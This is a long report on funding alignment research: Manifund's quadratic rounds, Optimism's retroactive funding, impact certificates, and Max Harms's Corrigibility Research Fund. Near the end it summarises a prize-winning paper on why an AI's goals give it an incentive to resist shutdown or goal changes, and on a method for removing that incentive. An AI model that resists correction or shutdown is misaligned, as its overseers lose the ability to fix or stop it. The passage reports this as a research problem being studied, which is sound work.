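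Apart from Lightcone and Act I, ten projects in the list were clearly about AI safety. Together they received $4,110, about 4% of the money. Animal welfare projects received more than a third. But the round was for community projects, so it doesn't show how donors would divide money among research proposals. Manifund offered to run a round on technical AI safety if a sponsor wanted one.

Some readers worried about the source of the money. One, who ran an EA organisation, did not want to depend on Manifund's vetting of an anonymous donor after the fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor. Others replied that few groups would investigate the source of a gift of $5,000 or less. Another reader wanted donors to be able to vote against harmful projects. Manifund leaned against this because it might cause drama, and a commenter added that a few people with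 a grudge could use small negative votes to cut off someone's funding. The lack of any way to object matters more in alignment research, where some projects could speed up dangerous capabilities, but a veto by a few informed reviewers would be a better solution than negative votes.

In October 2024, Manifund said it would write up the results "someday". Follow-up reports from the 54 projects would help, but the matches were so small that few could have changed much, and half the projects received less than a newcomer can request from BlueDot Impact in an afternoon.

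### Can donors judge alignment research?

Arepo and his partner took more care than most small donors would, spending three evenings going through the list separately and then comparing notes. They were surprised by how often they disagreed. Arepo found the AI proposals noticeably less well constructed than the animal welfare ones, with less convincing track records. He admitted that he was more sceptical than many about the danger from AI, and suggested that the better AI projects might already have funding elsewhere.

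Arepo supported WhiteBox's interpretability fellowship because the proposal was well presented, the team had a good track record, costs in Southeast Asia were low, and interpretability was the kind of technical safety work Arepo felt most positive about. These are sensible reasons, but none of them concerns whether the research would teach anyone anything about AI models. An expert who reads applications quickly relies on some of the same signs, but can also notice when a method won't work.

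Chen admitted to the same difficulty. He recommended a project on how language models represent concepts internally, but wrote that he didn't know much about its merits and was highlighting it because Joseph Bloom, an earlier grantee whose work had impressed people, was overseeing it. The project had then raised none of the $6,400 it wanted, while a documentary about a Californian AI bill had raised $16,000. In 2025 Chen described videos on AI safety as some of Manifund's most popular projects. Marcus Abramovitch, one of its regrantors, wrote in the newsletter *The Fox Says* that he had started measuring the value of such videos because their results are easier to assess than those of technical work. If even the people who run a funding platform find videos easier to assess, a public vote with matching money would probably favour them too.

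Some individual donors do choose technical work. In Manifund's first year, about 40 individual donors gave $95,000 through its open call. The largest gift, $25,000, went to Bloom, who already had a grant from Abramovitch and a strong recommendation from Neel Nanda. The donor may well have judged the work independently, but following the experts would have led to the same choice. Where donors do follow experts, a sponsor could more simply give the experts the money to distribute.

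Donors can better judge things they have already used, so Manifund advised participants to give based on how much value they had already got from a project rather than on its plans. Alignment researchers know which software libraries, datasets, tutorials and workspaces help them. These are often public goods, since many people use them and nobody has much reason to pay for them. A quadratic round in which alignment researchers fund such resources would fit the theory behind quadratic funding much better than a public vote on research proposals.

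The field is small enough for an organiser to check each donor's identity by hand, which would prevent most Sybil attacks. Collusion would be harder to prevent, because the donors would know one another and many would have their own tools in the round. The organiser could use the original formula, so that a gift to one's own project attracts no matching funds unless other people support it too. Publishing every gift would also make trades easier to spot. Researchers should also have to give some of their own money, even if only $10. Such a round would still leave out theorists whose work nobody uses yet.

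## Retroactive funding: Optimism's rounds

Judges in a retroactive round can see a project's results before funding it, so they don't have to guess what it will be worth, as donors in a quadratic round often do. The largest trial of retroactive funding comes from Optimism, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) puts total funding for Optimism's first four rounds at over $100 million. Optimism has since paused the programme.

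### An exit for public goods

The Optimism team and Vitalik Buterin published the plan in July 2021. In *Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, Buterin (2021) argued that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be, though he conceded that they often disagree about the past too. The team pledged all its profits from sequencing, the job of putting users' transactions in order, until it handed that job to a wider group.

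The plan borrows from startups. Investors fund companies that earn nothing because they hope to sell their shares later, which they call an exit. Developers of a free software library can't offer investors an exit. Under the plan, a "results oracle", a body that judges finished work, would provide one by buying tokens that successful projects had issued. Matuschak explains in *Retroactive public goods funding* that the oracle's offer sets a minimum price for a project's tokens, so someone who expects that minimum to rise will pay more than the current minimum.

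Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a one in three chance of proving useful, in which case the oracle will pay $500,000. A risk-neutral investor who is sure the oracle will keep its promise would pay up to about $167,000 for a claim on that payment, so the project can be funded. If the investor sees only a 60% chance that the oracle will still have money and will recognise good work, the claim is worth $100,000, equal to the project's cost. At 50% it is worth about $83,000, and the project isn't funded. Investors therefore have to trust the oracle years before it pays anyone.

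### Six rounds

Optimism paid out the later rounds in its own token, OP. Gitcoin's *Optimism RetroPGF 3* (2024) puts the value of the third round's 30 million OP at about $90 million when the projects received it.

| Round | Voting | Voters | Money | Projects | What voters decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | just over 20 | $1M | 58 paid | an amount for each project |
| 2 | 2023 | 71 | 10M OP | 195 paid | an amount for each project |
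| 3 | late 2023 | 145 | 30M OP | 501 paid, of 643 | an amount for each project |
| 4 | mid-2024 | 108 | 10M OP | about 200 | weights for 16 metrics |
| 5 | 2024 | 111 | 8M OP | 79 paid, of about 130 | shares for projects in one category |
| 6 | late 2024 | 138 | 2.4M OP | three categories of 20 to 30 | shares for projects in one category |

After each of the first two rounds, Optimism changed the formula that turned votes into money. In Round 1, it added up the square roots of the votes each project received. In Round 2 it added up the votes themselves, and in Round 3 it took the median, or middle vote. In each round, it then scaled the results to fit the pot.

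The formula for combining votes can change which project ranks higher. Suppose five voters give project A 10, 10, 10, 10 and 1,000 tokens, and three voters give project B 100 tokens each. A has the higher mean (208 to 100), but B has the higher median (100 to 10).

| Formula | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Square roots, Round 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Totals, Round 2 | 78% | 22% |
| Median, Round 3 | 9% | 91% |

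When Optimism adds up the votes, one enthusiastic voter can win most of the money for a single project. Taking the median instead keeps that one vote from having this effect, so cheating takes many more people. It also lets voters skip projects outside their expertise without hurting those projects.

But because awards depended on the median vote, voters who gave a little to many projects they liked were cutting the awards of projects that others loved, which many voters didn't expect. Carl Cervone, a co-founder of Open Source Observer, which measures the use of open-source software, analysed the 21,813 votes of Round 3 in *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (2024). A project called Modular Crypto received 50 votes, 18 of them for more than 25,000 OP, but 31 small votes and a zero pulled its median down. Aestus Relay received only 22 votes but had a high median, because few lukewarm voters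 voted on it. Immunefi's median was 130,000 OP, and it would have been 165,000 with one fewer vote of zero.

Briman and colleagues tested the formulas of the first four rounds against seven properties that a voting rule might have. The Round 2 rule has five of them, and the Round 3 rule has none. The Round 3 rule makes the result harder for one person to distort, but it can cut a project's funding when voters give that project more.

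None of the four formulas is strategyproof, so voters can sometimes do better by misstating their views. Suppose ten voters each have 100 tokens to divide between two projects under the Round 2 rule. Nine give everything to B, and the tenth thinks A deserves 10% of the money. A gets 1% if she votes honestly, but the 10% she wanted if she gives it all her tokens. Briman and colleagues recommend a rule that removes this incentive by adding imaginary votes and adjusting them until the medians sum to the budget, but they tested it only in simulations with artificial voters.

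### Five minutes for each project

No formula could make up for how little time the voters had. Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024) reports that the team excluded 967 applications, many of them spam, and still put 643 projects before the voters. The median voter spent 16 hours on the round. Cervone found that the average voter gave an opinion on more than 200 projects, so a voter who matched both figures had under five minutes per project. One voter called the result "spray and pray". Fast Grants' reviewers had about as long per application, but they were reading a short form from the head of a laboratory, while Optimism's voters had to work out what a project had achieved from figures its applicants had chosen.

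Voters also picked which projects to look at, and many picked ones they already knew and liked. A project needed 17 votes to receive anything, so applicants wrote to voters asking for support. In a small poll, voters reported receiving more than 15 such messages each. Several people called the round a popularity contest.

Cervone found that projects with at least 36 votes had higher medians than projects with fewer. He used the number of votes as his measure of fame, but good work attracts votes too, so this doesn't show how much of the money was due to fame. The Round 6 results of his own organisation, Open Source Observer, are more telling. *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)* (2024) reports that, of its two entries, the reports and analyses, which voters had read, received 88,000 OP, while the underlying data system, which had taken far more effort, received 36,000. Cervone is an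 interested party, but winners rarely complain that voters paid too much for the wrong part of their work.

Social ties affected both who voted and how they voted. According to Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* post on voting badges, earlier voters chose 42 of the new voters for the third round, and the 50 projects that earned the most in Round 2 chose another 24. Voters could publish lists of suggested votes, and a few used them to promote their own projects.

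The rules against voting for oneself seem to have held better. According to Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* post on conflicts of interest, staff checked a random sample of ballots and found no violations. They knew of one voter who had knowingly backed a group he belonged to, and they took away his badge. In Round 6, voters declared 79 conflicts among 4,170 votes, or about 2%. Declarations don't cover friendships and debts, and Optimism acknowledged the deeper problem that experts on a subject usually work on projects that want the money.

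Optimism dealt with the overload in Rounds 5 and 6 by randomly assigning each voter to one category, which in Round 6 held 20 to 30 projects. Random assignment also made it useless for an applicant to lobby every voter, since most would not have the project on their ballot.

The smaller ballots didn't produce agreement. In Round 6, regular voters and invited guests disagreed sharply about which projects deserved the most. Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* found that experts in Round 5 voted differently from non-experts. This disagreement counts against Buterin's premise, though perhaps less than it seems to, because voters never agreed on what "useful" meant. Some in Round 3 refused to reward projects that had raised venture capital. Many rewarded what was good for Ethereum as a whole, while Optimism wanted to encourage work that brought users to its own network. By Cervone's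 count, less than 20% of the Round 3 money went to projects that directly earned Optimism fees.

### Voting on numbers instead of projects

In Round 4, Optimism had voters assign weights to 16 metrics, such as transactions, fees and numbers of users, instead of judging individual projects. A program then applied the weights to every project. Voting took much less effort. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* review gives an average of 2 hours per voter, and 71% of the voters surveyed thought the metrics were more accurate than reading applications. The money also became more concentrated. The median project received 13,000 OP, down from 45,000 in Round 3, and the top fifth of applicants received about 70% of the total.

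In a survey before the vote, 39% of respondents preferred metrics of quality and 16% preferred metrics of growth. Open Source Observer found that on the ballots, growth metrics received 41% of the allocation and quality metrics 9%. Only 38 people answered the survey and 108 voted, so the two groups may have had different preferences. But growth is also easier to count than quality, and voters may have trusted those numbers more.

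Ten of the 16 metrics depended on a model that estimated which accounts belonged to real people. Some voters thought it excluded too many genuine users, and others thought it included bots. Some chose logarithmic versions of a metric, in which a project with ten times the transactions scores only slightly higher, but did not seem to understand how this affected the payments. Others could choose weights to favour the projects they already liked.

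Once a metric affected funding, people worked to raise it, as Goodhart's law predicts and as entrants did in ARC's scored contest. Most voters added a bonus for open-source code, and 94 projects qualified for it. An audit found problems with 20 of them, such as files under a conflicting licence or code that nobody could match to the running program. Round 4 also required applicants to publish their code. Cervone found in *What’s been the impact of Retro Funding so far?* that more than 50 projects made theirs public in order to apply, some of them months or years after launch. That may be a gain, since other people can now read the code, but he couldn't tell whether the projects would keep working in public.

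In 2025 Optimism set aside up to 8 million OP for developer tools and up to 8 million for applications, to be paid monthly, according to its *The Evolution of Retro Funding in 2025*. Voters now chose between algorithms that measured impact in different ways. Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* acknowledges that this was too abstract, and that many voters had picked whichever algorithm most favoured the projects they liked. Optimism dropped the vote and put Open Source Observer in charge of the algorithms, under the Optimism Foundation's oversight.

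Recipients liked the monthly payments and reasonably wanted the rules to stay the same, because it is hard to plan around a reward whose definition changes every few months. But each change was an attempt to fix a fault in the previous version.

### The pause

After the 2025 season, Optimism cut its combined budget for tools and applications by more than two thirds, to 3.65 million OP for tools and 1.35 million for applications. Its *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* gives "unclear ROI" (return on investment) as the reason.

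In January 2026 the Foundation announced that the programme would not run for at least 12 months. According to Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) post, the organisation wanted to concentrate on its core software and become profitable, and had found it inefficient to spread decisions over many groups. The Foundation may propose another use for the roughly 775 million OP reserved for retroactive funding. It also proposed using half of the network's revenue to buy OP tokens for a year. Token holders approved the buybacks, and by August the Foundation had bought about 9.45 million OP, according to EconoTimes' *Optimism Buyback Passes 9.45 Million OP Tokens in Three Purchases* (2026).

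The reserve is nearly 13 times what Rounds 2 to 6 paid out. In November 2024, Cervone (2024) said in the talk *Optimism Retro Funding* that another 800 million OP was planned for future rounds. Anyone who funded a project then in the hope of a later reward had 14 months before Optimism withdrew. Optimism broke no contract, and it may bring the programme back. But the theory of retroactive funding depends on investors believing in a distant payment, and the largest retroactive funder withdrew within five years of promising one.

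Other networks still use retroactive funding. In September 2026, holders of the cryptocurrency Zcash voted on 37 proposals for retroactive grants (*Q3 Coinholder-Directed Retroactive Grants Program Voting Now Open!*, 2026).

### Did the promise draw in new work?

Cervone compared projects before and after Round 3. Over the year to May 2024, the number of full-time developers on 315 projects from that round grew by 13.9%, while the number on 852 projects that had never received retroactive money fell by 0.4%.

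Cervone's other figures weaken the case that the funding had a large effect. Projects whose first round was Round 3 grew by only about 8%, while 176 projects that had never been paid and first applied in Round 4 grew by 18%. Growing projects seem to be the ones that apply. More than half of the year also fell before anyone received Round 3 money. Cervone warns against reading the figures as cause and effect. His organisation received money from Optimism and later ran its algorithms.

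Round 4 gives further reason to doubt that the promise of a reward motivated the work. It rewarded work from October 2023 to May 2024, but Optimism announced the round only around the end of March, when six of the eight months had passed. Three quarters of the projects were new to the programme. When Optimism surveyed recipients, 41% said they had not applied before because they didn't know that the programme rewarded their kind of work, so the promise can't have motivated them until they learned of it.

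In interviews with dozens of builders in 2025, younger teams often described the rewards as decisive because the money let them hire people or keep going, while established projects said the rewards made no difference to their plans. Analysts suggested funding a random half of the borderline projects and following both halves, which would have been the first fair test of the rewards' effect. Nobody seems to have run this test before the pause.

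The nearest thing to such a test concerns ordinary funding. *Measuring the Invisible* (2026) estimates how active open-source projects supported by the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, would have been without the money, and compares that with what happened. Funded projects recorded roughly 2.4 times as many code changes as expected, though the figure is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its exact size. The number of contributors didn't detectably change, so the money seems to have bought more time from people already on the projects rather than bringing in new ones. Retroactive funding has the harder task of attracting people before any money is paid.

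### What carries over to alignment research

Optimism had unusually good data, because every transaction on its network is public and a program can trace which software packages depend on which others. Some alignment work produces similar data. A funder could count the projects that use an interpretability library such as SAE Lens, or the developers who test their agents on a benchmark such as AgentDojo. A person would still need to check the count, since a tool can be popular with people who are only making models more capable.

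Theoretical work leaves almost no record of its use, and its value may take years to appear. ARC set out the ELK problem in December 2021, and related experiments on getting language models to reveal what they know were still appearing in 2025. A round that looked back eight months, as Round 4 did, would have funded the work people were discussing at the time.

The longer a retroactive fund waits, the better it can judge the work, but the weaker the incentive for researchers. Suppose a fund promises $100,000 for good work, payable in five years, and a researcher sees a 50% chance that the fund will survive and choose well. With interest at 10% a year, the promise is worth about $31,000 today. The fund would have to promise around $320,000 to match a $100,000 grant paid today, and more for someone living on savings. An alignment funder could raise the odds by putting the money in a trust that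 has to pay out on a fixed date, a requirement Optimism's reserve did not have.

The attention problem is easier to solve. A panel could give each judge 20 or 30 pieces of work at random, as Optimism eventually did, and collect the scores before any discussion. Alignment is a small field, so conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid than at Optimism. Judges from neighbouring subjects would help, though the split between regulars and guests in Round 6 suggests that they would reward different things than alignment researchers would.

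Retroactive funding also works badly as a substitute for wages. In *Joan's RPGF6 Reflections*, a Round 6 voter objected to employers who underpaid for commissioned work and told people they could always apply for a reward later. She thought commissioned work should come with a secure paycheck, not a "lotto ticket", and that retroactive funding suits work that nobody could or should have planned. An alignment funder who wants a particular experiment should therefore pay for it in advance. Retroactive rewards are much better suited to a researcher who notices an unexpected failure in a model and writes it up without a grant.

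## Paying for finished alignment work: impact certificates and the Corrigibility Research Fund

Optimism had a large reserve, more than a hundred voters and data on every project. People concerned with AI alignment have tried paying for finished work with far less, usually a few thousand dollars at a time and one or two judges.

### The Impact Purchase

In 2015 Paul Christiano and Katja Grace set aside $10,000 to pay people for good they had already done. Christiano funded the AI Alignment Prize two years later, and Grace studies how AI is likely to develop. In *$10k of Experimental EA Funding*, they invited submissions for a series of small rounds. Applicants stayed in the running for every later round unless they withdrew.

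Buyers received a share of the credit for the work, which Christiano and Grace called a certificate of impact. Ben Kuhn sold them half the credit for his review of research on donation matching, and told his readers to think of the review as only half as good a deed as before. The sale has no legal force, and nobody can check whether a seller still takes pride in all of the work. But sellers have to ask for the sum that would make up for no longer having done the good themselves, so a translator and a blogger can state their prices on the same scale.

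*2015 impact purchase* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) describes setting the payments by a "truthful" auction, in which sellers do best by stating the lowest price they would really accept. Suppose the buyers can afford one of two projects. They value the first at $3,000 and the second at $2,000, and both sellers ask for $1,000. The first project wins because it offers $3 of value per dollar, compared with $2 for the second. Its seller receives $1,500, the highest price at which it would still offer $2 of value per dollar. The seller would have received the same $1,500 by asking for $1,400, and would have lost the sale by asking for $1,600.

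The first round drew eight submissions, including research, translation, party planning, mentoring, teaching and a gift to the charity GiveDirectly. According to *Impact purchase first round results* (2015), the price of Kuhn's review implied that about $1,200 would buy an investigation as good as his. The organisers stressed that their evaluations were rough and asked people not to infer much from their choices.

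In the third round, Christiano and Grace paid $1,700 for one seventieth of the credit for organising an effective altruism group in Melbourne. That implied a price of $119,000 for all the credit, nearly twelve times the Impact Purchase's entire budget and much more than the price in the previous round. The sale of such a small share shows little about what anyone would pay for the rest. Outside buyers also spent about $900 on sellers' certificates in this round, and another $700 on certificates that Christiano and Grace had bought earlier. One of these buyers was Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later helped to set out the main objection to such markets.

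In *Rounds 1 – 5* (2015), Christiano and Grace estimated a project's value partly from the donations it had prompted, which can work for outreach but not for a theorem about AI agents. They also reported trouble evaluating projects accurately, avoiding bias, dividing credit for joint work and getting people to take part. After five rounds they had spent half the money. To simplify the last round, they asked sellers for only a one-sentence description and a price (*Final round of the impact purchase*, 2015). Paying for finished work still required judging it, and that took too much effort for sums of $1,000 a round.

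Christiano and Grace still preferred judging finished work to judging plans, partly because other people can learn from an honest evaluation. But *Projections vs. Evaluations* (2015) acknowledges that somebody must pay at the start, so a large funder often has to make a prediction anyway. They suggested letting small projects grow as they proved themselves, or having interested philanthropists or the people doing the work pay first. Kuhn had finished his review before he sold any of it, so the purchase could encourage only his future work.

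### How a certificate moves the risk

An investor can fund a project before the work is done by buying part of the credit for it. Suppose a researcher sells an investor half the credit for a project for $10,000. A year later, a funder who pays for good results values the whole project at either $40,000 or nothing.

| Funder's valuation | Investor | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | receives $20,000, a gain of $10,000 | has $30,000, counting the first $10,000 |
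| Nothing | loses $10,000 | keeps $10,000 |

Without the investor, the researcher would end up with $40,000 or nothing. If success and failure are equally likely, the average is $20,000 either way, but with the sale the researcher can pay the rent in the meantime. The investor breaks even at a 50% chance of success, and will want better odds to compensate for the risk. As with Optimism's rewards, any doubt about whether the funder will pay raises the chance of success an investor needs.

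The researcher keeps half so that they still gain financially from doing the work well. Paying $10,000 for half values the whole at $20,000, so investors who care only about the average return must think the project has about an even chance of being worth $40,000. Other funders can use that forecast without reviewing the proposal themselves, provided that the investors know something about the project.

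### Manifund's markets

Manifund tried this in 2023 with small projects meant to improve forecasting. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, agreed to be the final buyer. The projects included a forecasting tournament for university students and a news site built around prediction market odds. Their founders offered shares in the credit, and investors bid for them before anyone knew how the projects would turn out. Manifund also let entrants in Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest sell a share of any prize they might win. The later payment was easier to define there because the contest's judges would set it.

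A certificate's final value is whatever the last buyer decides to pay. An investor in the forecasting projects therefore had to predict Alexander's opinion as well as the project's success. His opinion may closely match a project's success when success is easy to see, such as whether a site attracts readers. But experts may disagree for years about whether a new idea in alignment theory worked, so a shrewd investor would study the buyer's views at least as closely as the research.

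One small round also can't show whether the prices were good forecasts. With 20 projects, the correlation between opening prices and final values would have to be above about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.2 for 100 projects. The prices must come from several people bidding against one another, because if a single investor accepts the founder's valuation, the price mostly reflects the founder's opinion.

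### Investors share the gains but not the harm

Cotton-Barratt and a writer who goes by Ofer argued in 2022 that certificate markets may reward projects that would predictably do more harm than good. A certificate's value can't fall below zero, so its owner loses the same amount whether the project achieves nothing or causes a disaster.

Suppose a project costs $30,000 and has an even chance of doing $100,000 worth of good or $300,000 worth of harm. On average it leaves the world $100,000 worse off, before counting its cost. But the certificate pays $100,000 or nothing, so it is worth $50,000 to an investor, a profit of $20,000. A careful grantmaker would refuse the project, but in a market it needs only a few investors who care about the return or misjudge the danger. Shareholders in an ordinary company also can't lose more than they put in, but courts and regulators can make the company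 pay for some of the damage it does, which they can't do to a project that brings dangerous AI closer.

One proposed fix is for the final buyer to pay no more than a project's expected value when it began, counting possible harm. The project above had negative expected value at the start, so the buyer would pay nothing even if it succeeded, and investors who knew this would stay away. The rule depends on the buyer remembering how dangerous the project was, which is difficult because a risk that came to nothing tends to look small afterwards.

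This cap also discourages good long shots. Suppose a harmless project costs $50,000 and has a one in ten chance of a result worth $1 million, so its expected value is $100,000, twice its cost. If the buyer pays at most $100,000, and only when the project succeeds, an investor can expect $10,000 and won't fund it. A better rule would pay the full value of the success, minus the harm that might have happened multiplied by how likely harm was compared with success. The harmless project would then earn $1 million if it succeeded. In the earlier example, harm was as likely as success, so the deduction would be $300,000 and the buyer would pay nothing. If harm had been a tenth as likely as success, the deduction would be $30,000 and the buyer would pay $70,000.

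Another fix is to screen projects before anyone can invest in them. This brings back a committee that judges proposals, although it only has to decide whether a project is dangerous, not which one is best. Investors could also put down a deposit that they lose if the project does harm. In the example, a deposit of more than $40,000 would wipe out the expected profit. But someone would still have to establish that harm occurred and that the project caused it, and many honest backers of small projects could not afford to tie up the money.

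Alignment research that also speeds up AI capabilities is a difficult case for all of these fixes. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and a better product. A judge can read about the safety benefit in a paper, but the acceleration is spread across many companies, and nobody can trace it to particular papers. A careless buyer might even count adoption by the big labs as evidence of success and pay more for the research that did the most to speed them up. Screening projects before they start is the most promising answer, because a reviewer can ask who else would want the result, while a judge looking back will probably never see the damage.

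Even people who agree on the danger disagree about how strict the screen should be. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms (2026) says he is very averse to funding capabilities research and moderately averse to funding work that Anthropic would be eager to hire someone to do. He contrasts this with the view of Neel Nanda, a Manifund regrantor, who, as Harms understands him, thinks some benefit to capabilities should not disqualify a project, since otherwise no good alignment work would get done. Harms replies that safety researchers have a duty to make sure they aren't inadvertently bringing disaster closer. A strict screen turns away useful work, especially in the areas closest to how companies train models.

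### The Corrigibility Research Fund's prizes

Max Harms's Corrigibility Research Fund also pays for finished work, with Harms again as the only judge. Peter McCluskey, a long-standing patron of alignment research, funds it with part of his philanthropic giving, and Lightcone Infrastructure hosts it. Harms is unpaid and may not award anything to himself, his family or anyone now at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. Excluding the institute matters because its staff won much of the AI Alignment Prize.

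Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals. Hudson, like Harms, is concerned with what the AI wants, not whether its developers can force it to obey.

Harms paid $27,000 to six researchers in July 2026, partly to learn how to run the process, and announced a further $48,000 on 30 September. According to his *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), the two rounds went to about two dozen researchers on roughly a dozen teams, an average of about $3,100 per researcher. Manifund reports that he hopes to give more than $60,000 in December. Researchers don't have to apply, because Harms searches forums and paper archives himself and asks people to tell him what he has missed. Early on he had received only seven emails, three of them about prizes, so the shortage of sellers that Christiano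 and Grace encountered in 2015 hasn't gone away.

Rubi Hudson won $14,000 for *Corrigibility Transformation*. The paper addresses the problem that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist having that goal changed. If an AI expects to score 100 points by blocking a change and 60 by accepting it, it would give up as many as 40 points to resist. Hudson's method has the AI predict what it would score if it could block changes without losing points, and then rewards it by that prediction when it accepts the change. Accepting now also brings 100 points, so resisting gains nothing and wastes effort. According to the paper's conference version, this can make nearly any goal corrigible without a loss of performance. Developers would still have to train a model that really has the modified goal, which is the part of alignment they find hardest.

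Harms thought that none of the past year's papers was a huge leap in understanding corrigibility, but that Hudson's was perhaps the clearest advance. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting, so reviewers from outside the alignment community also thought well of it. Hudson posted it in October 2025, months before the fund existed, so the prize can't have prompted it. Harms had missed it at the time. He also gave Hudson's new research group a $20,000 grant for further work, which is sensible for a funder who distrusts proposals, because Hudson had already produced a good result.

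Harms deliberately gave nothing to several of the people who had contributed most to the subject, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano, Nate Soares and Wei Dai. He wanted to reward work from the last few years by people who were still active in the area and had not already "made it". A prize based only on quality would probably have gone to some of the researchers he left out, but would have changed little about what they did next.

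His other standards favour work that could influence the systems companies build. He is unlikely to reward theory too esoteric to interest someone like Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, or ideas that don't fit with current machine learning. He excludes work he expects to speed up capabilities noticeably, and he is wary of work that makes corrigibility look safer than it is.

Harms said he might also award prize money for an equally good argument that corrigibility research is harmful, especially if it changed his mind. One commenter had argued along these lines that an AI that reliably obeys its controllers gives them enormous power, and doubted that existing institutions could restrain a small group who had it. The commenter thought solving corrigibility would make good futures modestly more likely and terrible ones much more likely. Harms answered that known checks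 on power could help, such as a 24-hour delay in which a governing body could block dangerous commands.

Harms noticed that his grant applicants repeated his own ideas back to him. Paying a critic protects against this somewhat, but he still decides which criticisms are good. The commenter's argument also shows that a fund can reward harmful work even when one careful person decides what to pay for. If the commenter is right, this fund is rewarding work that will do damage, and its judge might not refuse to pay for it because he believes in it more than anyone else.

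### One judge, a market or a vote

A single expert judge costs little and can act on reasons that a formula or a crowd would leave out. Harms could pass over the best-known people in the field because no one else had to agree. Most researchers on a subject as small as corrigibility would never get the 17 votes that Optimism required in its third round, however good their work was. If all 145 voters in that round spent the typical 16 hours, the voting took about 2,300 hours. At $50 an hour, that time was worth $116,000, more than Harms had awarded in prizes by the end of September.

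A single judge will also miss things, and the Norwegian study of grant reviews found that one reviewer's score is unreliable. Harms may be more reliable than those reviewers because a finished paper is easier to judge than a plan, but he tells readers not to take the exact size of each award seriously. Two more judges, scoring separately before discussing the papers, would show how much the awards depend on him. They might also have noticed Hudson's paper earlier.

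A market in certificates can add early money and the knowledge of people who have watched a researcher work, but it can't replace the judge, because the certificates are worth only what a final buyer will pay for them. The market would also need far larger sums than the fund has now. If December's $60,000 went to as many people as the first two rounds combined, the average award would be $2,500. An investor who bought half of an average winner's claim could expect no more than $1,250, even if the project were certain to win, and an hour or two spent studying it would use up much of the profit.

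The fund hopes researchers and investors will share prizes in this way, and it allows good work to win more than once, including in later years. A paper that looks minor in 2026 could earn more once its importance is clear, and mistakes in early awards would do less damage. Harms wants the prizes to become regular, predictable and large enough for people to aim at them, but the fund has no guaranteed money beyond this year. Someone deciding in December whether to spend six months on corrigibility would be relying on McCluskey to keep giving money, and on Harms to stay interested and think well of the result.
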